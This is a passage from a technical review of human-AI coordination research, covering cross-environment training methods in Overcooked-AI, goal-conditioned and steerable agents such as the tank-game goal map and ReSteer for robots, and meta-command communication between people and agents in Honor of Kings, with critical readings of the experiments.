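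They first tested cross-environment cooperation, or CEC, in a game much like the loop. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must go to different goals, one above them and one below. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 3 for every step on which the two occupy different goals. Scores are divided by 200, the points each agent would get from 100 steps on the goals. A perfect pair spends 3 steps walking and 97 on the goals, so it scores (97 × 2 − 3)/200 = 0.955. CEC agents scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs, in a layout they had never seen. Self-play agents trained on that layout did poorly with new partners. FCP agents did better there, but failed when the goals or starting positions moved.

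For Overcooked-AI, the researchers wrote a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained CEC agents for 3 billion steps on kitchens other than the five originals, then tested them on those five. In cross-play, CEC agents outscored agents that had trained on the test kitchens. On 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP agents scored zero. An agent that has seen only one kitchen can succeed with a fixed sequence of moves, which fails when the pots are somewhere else.

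Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half to play Counter Circuit and half to play Coordination Ring. With these people, CEC scored significantly higher than FCP but lower than E3T, a self-play method that sometimes makes the partner act at random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. E3T had the advantage of training on the test kitchens.

People still rated CEC agents as more adaptive, less frustrating and more enjoyable than the others, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that training in many kitchens teaches agents to avoid collisions because doing so helps in almost any kitchen. They also suggest that CEC agents scored lower because an agent that adapts to a person's poor plan shares its poor result. Some of the ratings favoured a version of CEC with extra training on the test kitchen, and people rated this version significantly above E3T.

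### Cross-Environment Co-Play

Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (November 2026), after finding that varied environments do not always get rid of conventions. In one test, two agents on a grid with two goals earned a reward only while both stood on the same goal. CEC agents coped with new goal positions as long as the partner was familiar, but did much worse with agents from other training runs.

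The same thing happened in Overcooked-AI. Zhang and colleagues placed several CEC agents in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, each facing up and holding an onion. Even after billions of training steps in varied kitchens, some agents tended to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

Cross-Environment Co-Play, or CECP, uses this disagreement to build a partner population. Its training has two stages.

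**Stage 1: partners.** The researchers train several agents separately by self-play, each in many kitchens. Partner i learns the policy that maximises

E[S(π, π; m)], with m drawn from the set of kitchens

This uses the same objective as CEC, with training repeated from different random starting points. As in FCP, the researchers saved versions of each agent from early, middle and late in training, so that the partners differed in skill. Each cooperator's population came from six agents, and the researchers kept two more for testing.

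**Stage 2: the cooperator.** The partners stop learning, and the researchers train a new agent with a random partner in a random kitchen:

J_CECP(π_C) = E[S(π_C, π_P; m)], with m drawn from the set of kitchens and π_P from the population

The cooperator now has to deal with new surroundings and new habits at the same time. Jha and colleagues had already tried to combine varied partners and varied kitchens, but had not got good results with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the cooperator an additional task, which is to predict the next state of the game. A recurrent network, one with a memory, condenses everything the cooperator has observed so far into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose the cooperator's action a_C. Another uses z and a_C to predict the next state s′. The prediction loss is

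L_pred = E[−log p(s′ | z, a_C)]

The loss is small when the network gave a high probability to what actually happened. For a probability of 0.8 it is about 0.2, and for a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The next state depends partly on the partner. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, the network can predict the new contents of the pot only by anticipating that action. Good predictions therefore require z to contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen. The complete objective is

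J = J_CECP − λL_pred

where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1,000. Without the prediction task, cross-play scores were clearly lower throughout training.

#### The human study

Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people online and randomly assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each participant played six 200-step games in random order, one with an agent from each of six methods: FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, CEC, CECP and PACE, which rewards the cooperator for identifying its partner. They drew the agent for each game from eight trained with that method, to avoid judging the method by one lucky training run.

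CECP had a significantly higher average return than each of the other methods across the two kitchens. The FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE agents had trained on the kitchen they were tested in, whereas the CEC and CECP agents had not. After each game, participants rated seven statements on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated CECP higher than the others for adapting to them, and lower for getting in their way and for being frustrating. The other statements covered consistency, human-like behaviour, enjoyment and overall coordination.

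The study didn't compare CECP with E3T, HSP or GAMMA, so it doesn't establish that CECP is the best method available. E3T had scored higher than CEC with people in the earlier experiment. The study also didn't test CECP without the prediction task, so we can't tell how much of the improvement with people came from predicting the next state and how much from the varied partners.

#### What the cooperator learns about its partner

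A simple classifier could predict from z whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late in training, and its accuracy rose as the game went on. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, the people it labelled as late-stage players reported the most experience with Overcooked, although the correlation was weak.

The cooperator acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot already held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a skilled partner, the cooperator usually dropped its onion into the nearer, right-hand pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it tended to go to the upper pot and complete that soup itself.

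#### Less diverse partners, better results

Zhang and colleagues also measured how diverse each method's partners were. They collected states from the partners' games, asked what each of N = 8 partners would do there, and calculated

D = E[H(π̄(· | s)) − (1/N) Σⱼ H(πⱼ(· | s))]

The first term is the entropy of the partners' average policy, and the second is the average entropy of their individual policies. D is 0 if all partners behave identically, and large if each partner strongly favors one move but different partners favor different moves. Subtracting the second term prevents partners from seeming diverse just because each acts at random.

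Averaged over the five original kitchens, D, which measures disagreement among partners, was 0.299 for CECP, 0.309 for FCP, 0.336 for MEP and 0.429 for CoMeDi. In the two kitchens used in the human study, it was 0.245 and 0.334 for CECP, and 0.456 and 0.493 for CoMeDi. Yet CECP scored higher with people, so more disagreement among partners, at least by this measure, is not enough to make a better cooperator. Diversity may still matter, since CECP also trained in many more kitchens and had the prediction task, either of which could have helped it. D also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether or not it affects how the partners need to work together.

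### Other approaches from 2026

**State blocking.** Kang and colleagues create varied partners without changing the kitchen. They choose one or more states of the game, s̃, and penalise partners for coming close to them:

R̃ = R − α Σ 1/(‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

Here R is the normal reward, s′ is the next state, α sets the strength of the penalty and ε prevents division by zero. Penalizing states along the clockwise route can teach a partner to go anticlockwise. The cooperator trains on the normal reward, half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners.

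Blocking a state that the task requires, such as picking up a dish, would produce a useless partner. The algorithm therefore estimates how much blocking each state lowers the expected return, ΔV, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). It raises β from 0 to 1 during training, so it chooses almost uniformly at first and later tends to avoid the states that are most damaging to block. In Counter Circuit, the average cross-play score was 168 with the full method, 119 when the algorithm chose states uniformly and 38 without the partners trained with blocked states.

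Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five original kitchens. State blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per soup and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. The competing methods included FCP, MEP, E3T, GAMMA and CEC, so this comparison is broader than the one in the CECP study. However, the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each kitchen, and they list only five training environments for CEC, which was designed to train on a very large number. Nobody has compared state blocking with CECP.

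**Choosing among specialists.** Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a single cooperator trained with many partners tends to become a generalist that does passably with everyone without adapting to anyone. They illustrate this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob can guess the number, for 1 point if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or pass for 0. He then learns the number. Each Alice has her own code, one of 24 possible. If Bob knows nothing about the code, a guess scores ¼ − ¾ = −0.5 on average, so always passing is a safe policy that needs no memory. Learning the code during the game can score far more, but that strategy is harder for a network to discover.

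One method groups simulated partners by how well they play with each other and trains a specialist for each group. During a game, other networks infer the partner's intention, such as fetching an onion, and the agent switches to the specialist for the group that fits best. This did at least as well as a single cooperator in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, it also gained more from a larger population. All the test partners were simulated, so whether people fall into such groups is still unknown.

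*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gives simulated partners human limits, taken from studies of perception and movement. The partners play a version of the game Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. They take 140 to 190 milliseconds on average to react, need a pause after each action and miss small changes in speed and angle.

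Twenty people played the game alone for comparison. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, while the limited partners pressed them 1.62 times and ordinary agents 6.12 times. Across 22 measures of play, the limited partners were closer to people overall, but ordinary agents were closer on five, including how often the players used no controls.

In cross-play, cooperators trained with the limited partners earned an average return of 250.8, about the same as those trained by the best existing methods (251.7 for a population-based method and 244.4 for FCP). Simmons and colleagues plan to test the agents with 100 people. Until that study is done, there is no evidence that more human-like delays improve teamwork with people.

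### Can simulated partners cover what people do?

Liang and colleagues object that populations can't include every way people play. Suppose a kitchen involves ten independent choices between two conventions, such as which way to walk and which pot to fill first. Partners can combine these choices in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, not counting differences in skill. A population of 24 partners includes at most 24 of these combinations. People who play in other ways may lead the cooperator into situations it has never met, where it can behave erratically.

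GAMMA addresses this by generating combinations that the original population lacks, but it can only work with the behaviour in its data, as the missing tomatoes showed. HSP comes with a more general argument, a proof that every human policy that is consistent and doesn't adapt has some hidden reward that would produce it. The set of possible biased partners is therefore wide enough in principle, but a practical sample of rewards may not include the right one. Real people also adapt. In the GAMMA study, participants' scores rose from game to game as they learned.

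A cooperator also may not need to train with every kind of partner. The watchful agent in the loop only needs to notice which way someone is walking, without knowing in advance who walks clockwise. CEC agents seem to have learned a similar ability to avoid collisions, and CECP agents to respond to a partner's skill. Carroll and colleagues also found that training with their cloned human model helped, even though it predicted the real participants much less accurately than it predicted the simulated ones.

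The human studies partly support this second reply, since several methods improved on self-play or FCP without covering everything people do. But the participants were mostly volunteers or online workers who played a simple video game for about a minute at a time. A person who works with an agent for weeks may develop habits that no training partner had, and the agent may have to adapt to them.

Almost all this evidence also comes from pairs. Kang and colleagues tested a group of four agents, without people, that had to reach four different goals, which can be assigned in 4! = 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own training partners and 77 with agents from other runs, while agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957. Liang and colleagues expect the data needed for their technique to grow exponentially with the number of players, so a method that works for two may become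 impractical for a larger team.

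## What is a steerable goal representation, and what did the goal map show?

The cooperators described so far learn about a partner only by watching. If a person wants tomato soup, the agent has to notice that the person keeps picking up tomatoes, and by then it may have put an onion in the pot. Telling the agent what to cook would be quicker, but this helps only if the agent's policy takes a goal as an input and has learned to act on it.

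### Policies that take a goal as an input

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | o, g), receives a goal g as well as an observation o. In the same kitchen, it might pick up an onion when g is "onion soup" and a tomato when g is "tomato soup". *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) cites an early example of such a policy from 1992.

Training usually repeats four steps:

1. A program draws a goal at random from a set of possible goals.
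2. The agent plays an episode with this goal as an extra input.
3. The agent gets a reward of 1 at each step on which the goal is achieved, and 0 otherwise.
4. The learning algorithm updates the network to increase the average return over all goals.

The policy therefore maximises

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r_g(sₜ)], with g drawn from the set of goals

where r_g(sₜ) is the reward for goal g in state sₜ. This resembles training with a partner population, except that the goal varies instead of the partner. One network can then serve many goals, but it needs much more data than a network with a single goal, as *PPAAS* (2025) points out in work on circuit design.

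An untrained agent also rarely achieves its goal, so it gets almost no reward to learn from, as *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) describes. Suppose a kitchen has 100 squares and an untrained agent ends each episode on a random one. If its goal is to end on a particular square, it succeeds about once in 100 episodes. *A tale of two goals* (2025) explains a common remedy, called hindsight relabelling. If the agent was supposed to reach square 12 but ended on square 57, the algorithm changes the goal in the record to square 57, so the failed attempt becomes a successful example of reaching square 57.

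All of this requires a program that can tell whether the agent has achieved its goal. The method in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) works with abstract goals only if someone can translate them into observable states, waypoints or rules that a program can check. For example, a program can easily check "Stand on square 57", but someone has to define what counts as being in the way before it can check "Keep out of my way".

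### What makes a goal steerable

A goal input does not by itself give a person control over the agent. A steerable goal representation has to meet three conditions:

- **A person can read it.** The 16 numbers that set a simulated partner's style in GAMMA fail this condition, because a person can't tell from them what the partner will do.
- **A person can change it while the agent runs.** Standard training doesn't prepare agents for this, because the goal stays the same for the whole episode. A cook trained in this way may never have held an onion while its goal was tomato soup, but it will be in exactly that situation if a person changes the order at the wrong moment.
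- **The agent's behaviour follows the goal, including goals that it did not meet in training.** Otherwise the person can only choose from a fixed menu.

Goals can take several forms, and each makes some instructions easy to give and others hard.

| Form of goal | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image mask | A white square over one enemy tank | Picks out an object without naming it | Can't easily express how to do something, or in what order |
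| Coordinate | "Grasp the object at [212, 140]" | Precise and compact | Hard to read without the picture, and out of date once the object moves |
| Logical condition | "I am holding the yellow sphere and my opponent can't see me" | A program can check it exactly | Limited to the facts that the designers have listed |
| Sentence | "Put the bowl in the sink" | Anyone can write one | May be ambiguous, and the agent may ignore it |
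| Style code | Passing 0.8, shooting 0.2 | Can express degree and manner | Settings may conflict, and people need to know what each number controls |

**Logical conditions.** XLand, a 3D game world from 2021, shows how many different goals one policy can handle. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe a set of about 200 basic statements, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere", each of which is either true or false at any moment. A goal consists of one or more options, and each option is a list of statements that must all be true. The reward for goal g in state s is

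r_g(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s)

where φᵢⱼ is 1 if statement j of option i is true, and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only if every statement in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if this holds for at least one option. Three options of three statements each allow more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

The agent receives the goal along with its view of the world. Its network estimates the return from pursuing each option in the goal alone, and concentrates on an option if that estimate is higher than its current estimate for the whole goal. In tests with goals held out from training, the agent earned at least some reward in every task that people could solve. This is good evidence that a policy can act on new goals, although earning some reward is a weak standard. The goal stayed the same throughout each game, so the tests did not show whether the agent could change course. The games had at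 most three players, and in the main tests the agent's partners and opponents were other programs.

**Sentences and style codes.** A football coach might ask a team to defend deep and counterattack quickly. It is hard to train artificial players on such sentences directly, because a program would struggle to judge whether the players had obeyed. Sun, Shen and colleagues avoid this problem in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2026) by dividing the work between two networks.

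The first network is the policy, which controls five players in a simulated football match. It receives ten numbers that describe a style of play, including how much to pass, shoot or spread out. Before each training episode, a program samples these numbers and adjusts the rewards, so that a high value for passing increases the reward for passing. The second network translates a sentence into the ten numbers. It uses a small language model and takes about 0.09 seconds per instruction.

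Sun and colleagues tested 30 instructions for each of six tactics. Instructions to play "tiki-taka", a style based on short passes, produced the most passes and possession. Instructions to "park the bus", or defend in numbers, produced a very high share of draws. They also varied four of the style numbers one at a time, and the matching behaviour changed almost in proportion. A person could therefore ask for a little more passing as well as a different tactic.

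Following instructions did not always help the team win. Teams playing all-out attack scored many goals but also conceded more, which lowered their win rate. An agent that follows instructions well may win less often than one that ignores them, so match results alone are a poor measure of steerability. The matches had no human players, and the playing style changed only between matches.

### How the goal map works

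Nguyen, Nguyen and Nahavandi introduced the goal map in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human Strategies* (2018) to stop agents from pursuing quick rewards that lower their long-term score.

In the test game, Multiple Tank Defence, one or two player tanks defend a base against five enemy tanks on a battlefield with ponds and walls. Destroying an enemy earns 10 points, and a new enemy then appears at a random place. The game ends when the base is destroyed or no players are left. Guarding the base earns no points, so agents learn to hunt tanks and leave the base exposed, which ends the game early.

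Guarding the base does not conflict with maximizing total reward, even though Nguyen and colleagues call this game "biased". A longer game gives the players more time to destroy tanks, so an ideal agent would protect the base to earn more points later. But an agent learning by trial and error may never discover this connection.

The goal map lets a person supply the missing strategy. The method works as follows:

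1. A person chooses a strategy for each player. In the paper's example, the yellow player should attack every enemy in its own region, and the green player should attack the enemy closest to the base.
2. The software turns the strategy into a goal map, which marks each player's targets on the battlefield.
3. It then makes a separate mask for each player. The mask is a black image with the same dimensions as the game screen and a white square for each target. The software shrinks the mask before passing it to the network.
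4. Other details go into a separate record, the metadata. These include the player's working region, its priority target and information about rewards. The training program uses them to teach the agent to pursue its targets.
5. The player's network has two convolutional branches, which detect patterns in images. One processes the game screen and the other processes the mask. Later layers combine the results and choose an action.
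6. The software trains one network for each agent, or for each group of agents that share a strategy. It uses asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), an algorithm in which several copies of the game run at once and all update the same network.

Once an agent has learned to pursue the white squares, a person can move them to new targets and the agent should follow without retraining. In the green player's mask, the white square always marks the enemy closest to the base, so an agent that attacks the marked tank also protects the base, which can help with the long-term aim.

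Goal maps are easy to read because the mask has the same layout as the screen. They are also designed to be changed during play. The experiments have to establish whether agents reliably follow the changes and whether this improves cooperation.

### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues trained agents for the two-player game with and without the goal map, for 10 million steps each. Training took three days with the map and two without it. They report that A3C with the map performed 200% better than plain A3C and also did better than a person who had played for up to 500,000 steps.

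The 200% figure probably means that the score tripled, because in a later paper some of the same researchers describe a score of 900 as 200% higher than one of 300.

They then tried three ways of using the map. The last column of the table divides the mean reward by the number of players.

| Set-up | Players | Mean reward | Mean steps per game | Reward per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, with targets changed during the game | 1 | 149 | 152 | 149 |
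| One agent and one person | 2 | 301 | 234 | 150.5 |
| Two players, each assigned one side of the battlefield | 2 | 363 | 295 | 181.5 |

The paper concludes that the goal map lets people change agents' behaviour in real time, that it helps agents cooperate with each other and with people in mixed systems, and that it is a promising framework for large systems. The results support these conclusions much less strongly than the scores suggest.

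The reward rose from 149 to 301 when a person joined the agent. This is about what we would expect if each player did as well as the agent alone, since two scores of 149 add up to 298. The games also lasted longer with two players, but two tanks may protect a base better than one even if they don't coordinate.

To show that the map helped the pair cooperate, the experiment needed a comparison in which a person played with a plain A3C agent. Nguyen and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report how many people took part, how skilled they were or how much the scores varied, so one good player could have produced the whole result.

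The highest score came from assigning one player to the left side and the other to the right, and it was 21% higher than the score for the agent paired with a person. Separate regions are a sensible way to prevent two tanks from chasing the same enemy. But the partner may have changed too, so the comparison does not show how much the regions helped. A better comparison would use the same two players with and without separate regions.

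Only the one-player set-up explicitly moved the agent's targets during the game. The paper gives no score for the same agent when its targets weren't moved, so the effect of moving them is unknown. It also doesn't report how often the agent attacked the marked tank. An agent that ignored the mask could still earn 149 points by shooting whatever was nearby.

The comparison with plain A3C has a different problem in that it doesn't isolate the effect of steering. The mask lets a person direct the agent, but it also shows the agent where important enemies are. The agent could in principle learn to find them on the screen, but the mask makes this unnecessary. The mask also came with an extra network branch and with reward information that the plain agent may not have had. Any of these could have raised the score.

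A follow-up, *A Visual Communication Map for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), shows how large an effect extra information can have. In its game, one robot carries milk bottles from a conveyor belt to a box and sometimes breaks down, and a second robot has to repair it. The researchers added symbols to the image to show whether the first robot was carrying a bottle or had broken down, but they did not give the robots targets.

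Even after 12 hours of training with plain A3C, the first robot picked up a bottle and got stuck. With the symbols, the pair took three hours to reach about 500 points, which the researchers calculated was the best possible score. A team with a second carrying robot reached 900 points with the symbols and 300 without them. A few marks on an image can therefore produce a large gain without any steering.

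To separate the two effects in the tank game, one could give the plain agent a mask that marks every enemy, keeping the same network and rewards. If that agent did as well as the one with the goal map, the human strategy would have added little.

The two tanks differ in objective and policy, since they have different targets and can have different networks, but the paper describes no difference in what they can see or do. The milk game is a better example of a mixed team because only one kind of robot can make repairs, but it had no human players. Teams had at most two players in the tank game and three in the milk game, so neither paper tested the method at a large scale.

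The 2019 article *Multi-agent behavioral control system using deep reinforcement learning* develops the idea further under the name "target map". Nguyen and colleagues tested it in the Atari game Seaquest and in their own game, Tank Battle, and found that guided agents earned higher average rewards than unguided ones. This extends the evidence to another game, but higher rewards still don't show how reliably an agent follows a change of target.

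### Measuring steerability in robots

Researchers in robotics now test this directly. Many robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A robot may carry out each of two instructions perfectly from the start, yet fail to respond when a person switches from one to the other halfway through.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, define a steerability coverage ratio for a pair of tasks, i and j:

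SCR = (number of states from which the robot can switch from i to j and from j to i) / (number of states from which it can complete i or j or both)

A switch counts as possible if the robot then completes the new task with at least a set probability. If a robot can complete at least one of the tasks from 80 states but can switch in both directions from only 20 of them, its ratio is 20/80 = 0.25.

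Testing every state is impractical, so the researchers sampled moments during ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene. At each moment they changed the instruction and recorded how often the robot completed the new task. They tried each combination of moment and new instruction ten times. The average success rate is the model's steerability score.

The three models tested each succeeded more than 90% of the time on single tasks, but their steerability scores were only 0.252 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.295 for MolmoAct and 0.403 for π0.5. Even the best model therefore failed to complete the new task about six times in ten. Switching tasks became harder as the original task progressed.

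Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People usually record demonstrations of one task at a time, so the camera image often reveals which task is under way. If every recording of a hand moving towards the oven ends with closing the oven, the model can learn to close it without using the instruction.

A failed switch can also mean that the robot understood the instruction but could not carry it out from an unfamiliar position. To find out whether the instruction affects the robot's choices, Chen and colleagues calculate the conditional mutual information between actions A and instructions L in state s:

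I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L)

This measure has the same form as the CECP study's measure of partner diversity, with instructions in place of partners, so it is zero if the robot acts the same way whatever the instruction. Across the models and training methods tested, it had a 0.74 correlation with steerability.

The ReSteer training method searches for states where this number is low. It then creates examples of the robot switching from one task to another at a similar stage, such as just before grasping an object. In simulation, the robot also learns from its own successful switches. The full method raised steerability in simulation by about 10 percentage points.

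The gains were larger on a real robot in a small kitchen. Chen and colleagues report that switches succeeded 7% of the time with the original π0.5 model, 33% after ordinary training on the kitchen tasks and 73% with ReSteer. However, their results for five individual switches average 24%, 40% and 84%, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. On one of those switches, ordinary training made the robot less steerable. When told to stop closing the oven and put a bowl on the shelf instead, the original model always succeeded, the model with ordinary training never did and ReSteer succeeded 80% of the time.

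*DeRail* (2026) also found that robots can depend too little on their instructions. When researchers interfered with the instruction, the robots often kept moving as if they were doing a sensible task. When researchers interfered with the camera images instead, the robots drifted, slowed down or moved erratically.

Tests can also change the goal before the robot starts. *CounterAlign* (2026) uses tests that vary the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. A robot that has memorised what to do in a familiar scene may pass when only the wording changes but fail when the task changes.

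### Choosing how to give the instruction

Some goals are hard to express in the form a robot accepts. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to accept six kinds of command: whole tasks, smaller steps, simple movements, paths for the gripper, points in the camera image and combinations of these. They used other AI models to label existing recordings, expanding 38,000 task descriptions into nearly 2 million commands.

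A person then controlled the robot by interrupting it with new commands, and pointed to things by clicking on the camera image. They had to wait at least two seconds between commands so that they could not drive the arm by hand. With all six kinds of command available, the robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

The best kind of command depended on the task. Points and paths worked best with unfamiliar objects, because the robot didn't need to know their names. Simple movements worked best when the task depended on the objects' relative positions. Task descriptions were reliable for familiar actions but never gave the best overall result.

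These findings support the goal map's use of a white square to mark a tank. Much like a click on a camera image, the square can direct an agent to something it can't name. But the results also suggest that a mask should be one of several ways to give a goal. For example, it would be hard to use white squares to tell a tank to wait behind a wall until its partner arrives.

There is also some evidence that changing the instruction can work better than retraining the robot. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) trained a separate model to choose instructions for a robot whose own network stayed fixed. With data from 10 attempts, this worked at least as well as retraining the robot on 50. It worked better in unfamiliar scenes, where retraining made the robot worse. The method helped with new tasks only if the robot already had the necessary skills, and the same limit would apply to a person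 who moves the targets on a goal map.

These robotics experiments all measure whether a single robot follows instructions. In a team, changing one agent's goal can leave its old job undone. If a person tells one cook to stop filling a pot and start serving soup, the other cook has to notice that the pot still needs an onion. A test of steerability for teams would therefore have to measure what the other members do after the change. Meta-commands, which both people and agents can send, are one way to tell those members about the change.

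## How can several people and agents exchange goals while they work?

A goal map lets a person direct agents, but the agents can't reply, and the method has no way to choose between different people's conflicting goals. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents Meta-Command Communication (MCC), a system that addresses both problems. MCC runs in Honor of Kings, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map and try to destroy the crystal in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, chosen from more than 100 with different abilities.

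Agents for this game could already control a hero better than the top 1% of players. But their larger plans, such as when to leave one part of the map to help in another, were unlike people's, and neither side could tell the other what it intended. MCC lets people and agents share their intentions using the same kind of message. Gao and colleagues tested it in teams of one to three people and two to four agents. Some of these teams had several people and several agents, a mix missing from the review by Hughes and Habli.

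### What a meta-command contains

A meta-command ⟨L, E, T⟩ specifies the location to go to, the event to carry out there, and the time limit. For "Come and kill the dragon", L is the dragon's position, E is attacking the dragon, and T is the time until the dragon is dead.

In practice, L is one of 144 cells in a 12-by-12 grid that divides the map. E is one of the game's 103 units, such as a monster or a defensive tower. T is always 20 seconds, because expert players in recorded games completed about 80% of such plans within that time.

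People drag a signal button to a point on the small map in the corner of the screen, as they would with human teammates, and the software converts the signal into a meta-command. It also converts the agents' meta-commands into signals that people can see. Each agent receives all the commands, picks one and follows it for 20 seconds, so a person who changes their mind may have to wait until the agent chooses again.

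### How agents learn to write, follow and choose commands

Gao and colleagues trained three networks one after another, since training them together would have taken too much computing power.

**The command encoder** produces the agents' own commands. It learned from recordings of games by the top 1% of players to predict where a player would be in 20 seconds, and which unit would be involved, from what the player could currently observe. It therefore imitates what experts went on to do, which may differ from the signals they sent to their teammates. Training reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the encoder's commands and those of experts from 4.96 to 0.44, where 0 means the two distributions match.

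**The action network** carries out a command. It is a goal-conditioned policy, and Gao and colleagues trained it by self-play, starting from a strong existing agent called WuKong. The network earns the usual game rewards, for example for gold, kills and damage to towers, plus α times an intrinsic reward for approaching the location:

r_int = |xₜ − L| − |xₜ₊₁ − L|

Here xₜ is the agent's position at time t, so the reward is the distance to the goal before the step minus the distance after it. An agent that moves from 5 cells away to 4 cells away gets 5 − 4 = 1. If it moves back, it gets −1. Ignoring discounting, an agent that starts 5 cells away earns a total of 5 by any route to the goal, so it gains nothing by walking in circles.

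The weight α determines how closely the agent follows commands. With a high enough α, agents completed nearly 100% of commands, but they won far fewer games because they also followed commands that got them killed. Gao and colleagues chose α = 16, at which agents completed 82% of commands, about the same share as people did, and still won about half their games against the best existing agents.

**The selector** decides which command to follow. It estimates how much reward each command will bring, using

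R = (game reward before reaching L) + β × (game reward after reaching L)

with β = 2. The extra weight reflects the idea that there is no point in travelling to the dragon if the agent can't kill it in time. Suppose one command would earn 3 points on the way and 1.5 at the destination, and another would earn 1 on the way and 3 at the destination. The first has the higher plain total, 4.5 against 4, but the selector prefers the second, because 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and 3 + 2 × 1.5 = 6. The full estimate also includes the discounted rewards from later commands.

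Each agent makes its own estimate, so two agents may join an attack on the dragon while a third defends another part of the map. If two human players call for help at opposite ends of the map, each agent likewise goes where it expects more reward. The formula gives no extra weight to a command because a person sent it or because that person's earlier requests went unanswered.

Win rates depended heavily on how agents chose which command to follow. In 600 matches against a team of WuKong agents, agents with the selector won 57.8%. Agents that ignored their teammates and followed only their own commands won 49.2%, which was still more than agents that always chose the nearest command (39.5%) or chose at random (18.5%).

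### The tests with people

The human tests, published in 2023, involved 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. They played with three kinds of agent without knowing which was which:

- MCC agents exchanged commands with people and used the selector.
- Random agents also exchanged commands, but chose between them at random.
- Base agents followed only their own commands. They ignored people's commands and sent none.

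Every team played against five base agents. Gao and colleagues stopped the agents on the human team from sending commands to each other, so that any benefit had to come from communication with people. They also slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to those of skilled players. Only one agent could send people a command every 20 seconds. The table shows how often each team won.

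| Agents on the team | 1 person (top 30%), 4 agents | 1 person (top 1%), 4 agents | 2 people (top 1%), 3 agents | 3 people (top 1%), 2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| MCC | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Teams with MCC agents won most often in every column. Win rates fell as people replaced agents, which is unsurprising because the opposing agents were stronger than the people. But MCC's advantage over the base agents stayed between 10 and 14 percentage points.

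This is better evidence than the goal-map study provides, because people also played with agents of similar ability that did not communicate. The size of the benefit is still uncertain. Each participant played 20 matches in the one-person teams, but Gao and colleagues do not report how many were with each of the three kinds of agent. If the matches were split equally, each figure in the first two columns comes from about 100 matches, and the 12-point lead with top players has a standard error of about 7 points. The benefit appears in all four columns, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

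The comparison also doesn't show which direction of communication helped, because the base agents neither obeyed people nor told them anything. People may have played better because they could send agents to the right place, or because they could use the agents' signals to decide where to go themselves. A test with agents that only listen and agents that only send could distinguish between these explanations.

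People followed the MCC agents' commands more often than the random agents' commands. Top players followed 78.5% of commands from MCC agents and 35.7% of those from random agents, while the less skilled group followed 73.4% and 41.1%, respectively. The MCC agents followed 73.1% of commands from top players and 61.2% of those from the less skilled group.

Top players followed 74.9% of each other's commands, and the agents' rate was 73.1%. Gao and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the selector values commands much as top players do. It is weak evidence, because two players who each accept about three-quarters of commands may accept different ones. In one game scene with three competing commands, the selector's choices matched the top players' rankings, which is more direct evidence but only a single example.

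Participants also rated the agents from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). The table gives the average rating from the less skilled group first, then from top players.

| Rating | Base | Random | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reasonably agents responded to commands | 2.3 / 2.2 | 2.7 / 2.5 | 4.0 / 4.1 |
| How reasonable the agents' own commands were | none sent | 1.9 / 1.7 | 4.3 / 4.4 |
| Overall preference | 2.7 / 2.5 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 4.3 / 4.5 |

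The random agents scored slightly higher than the base agents for their responses but much lower overall. Players apparently preferred the base agents, which ignored them, to the random agents, which sometimes obeyed but usually lost. Players had reason to care about winning, since they were told to win as often as possible and earned $2 per victory on top of $5 per match.

### Who decides what the agent does?

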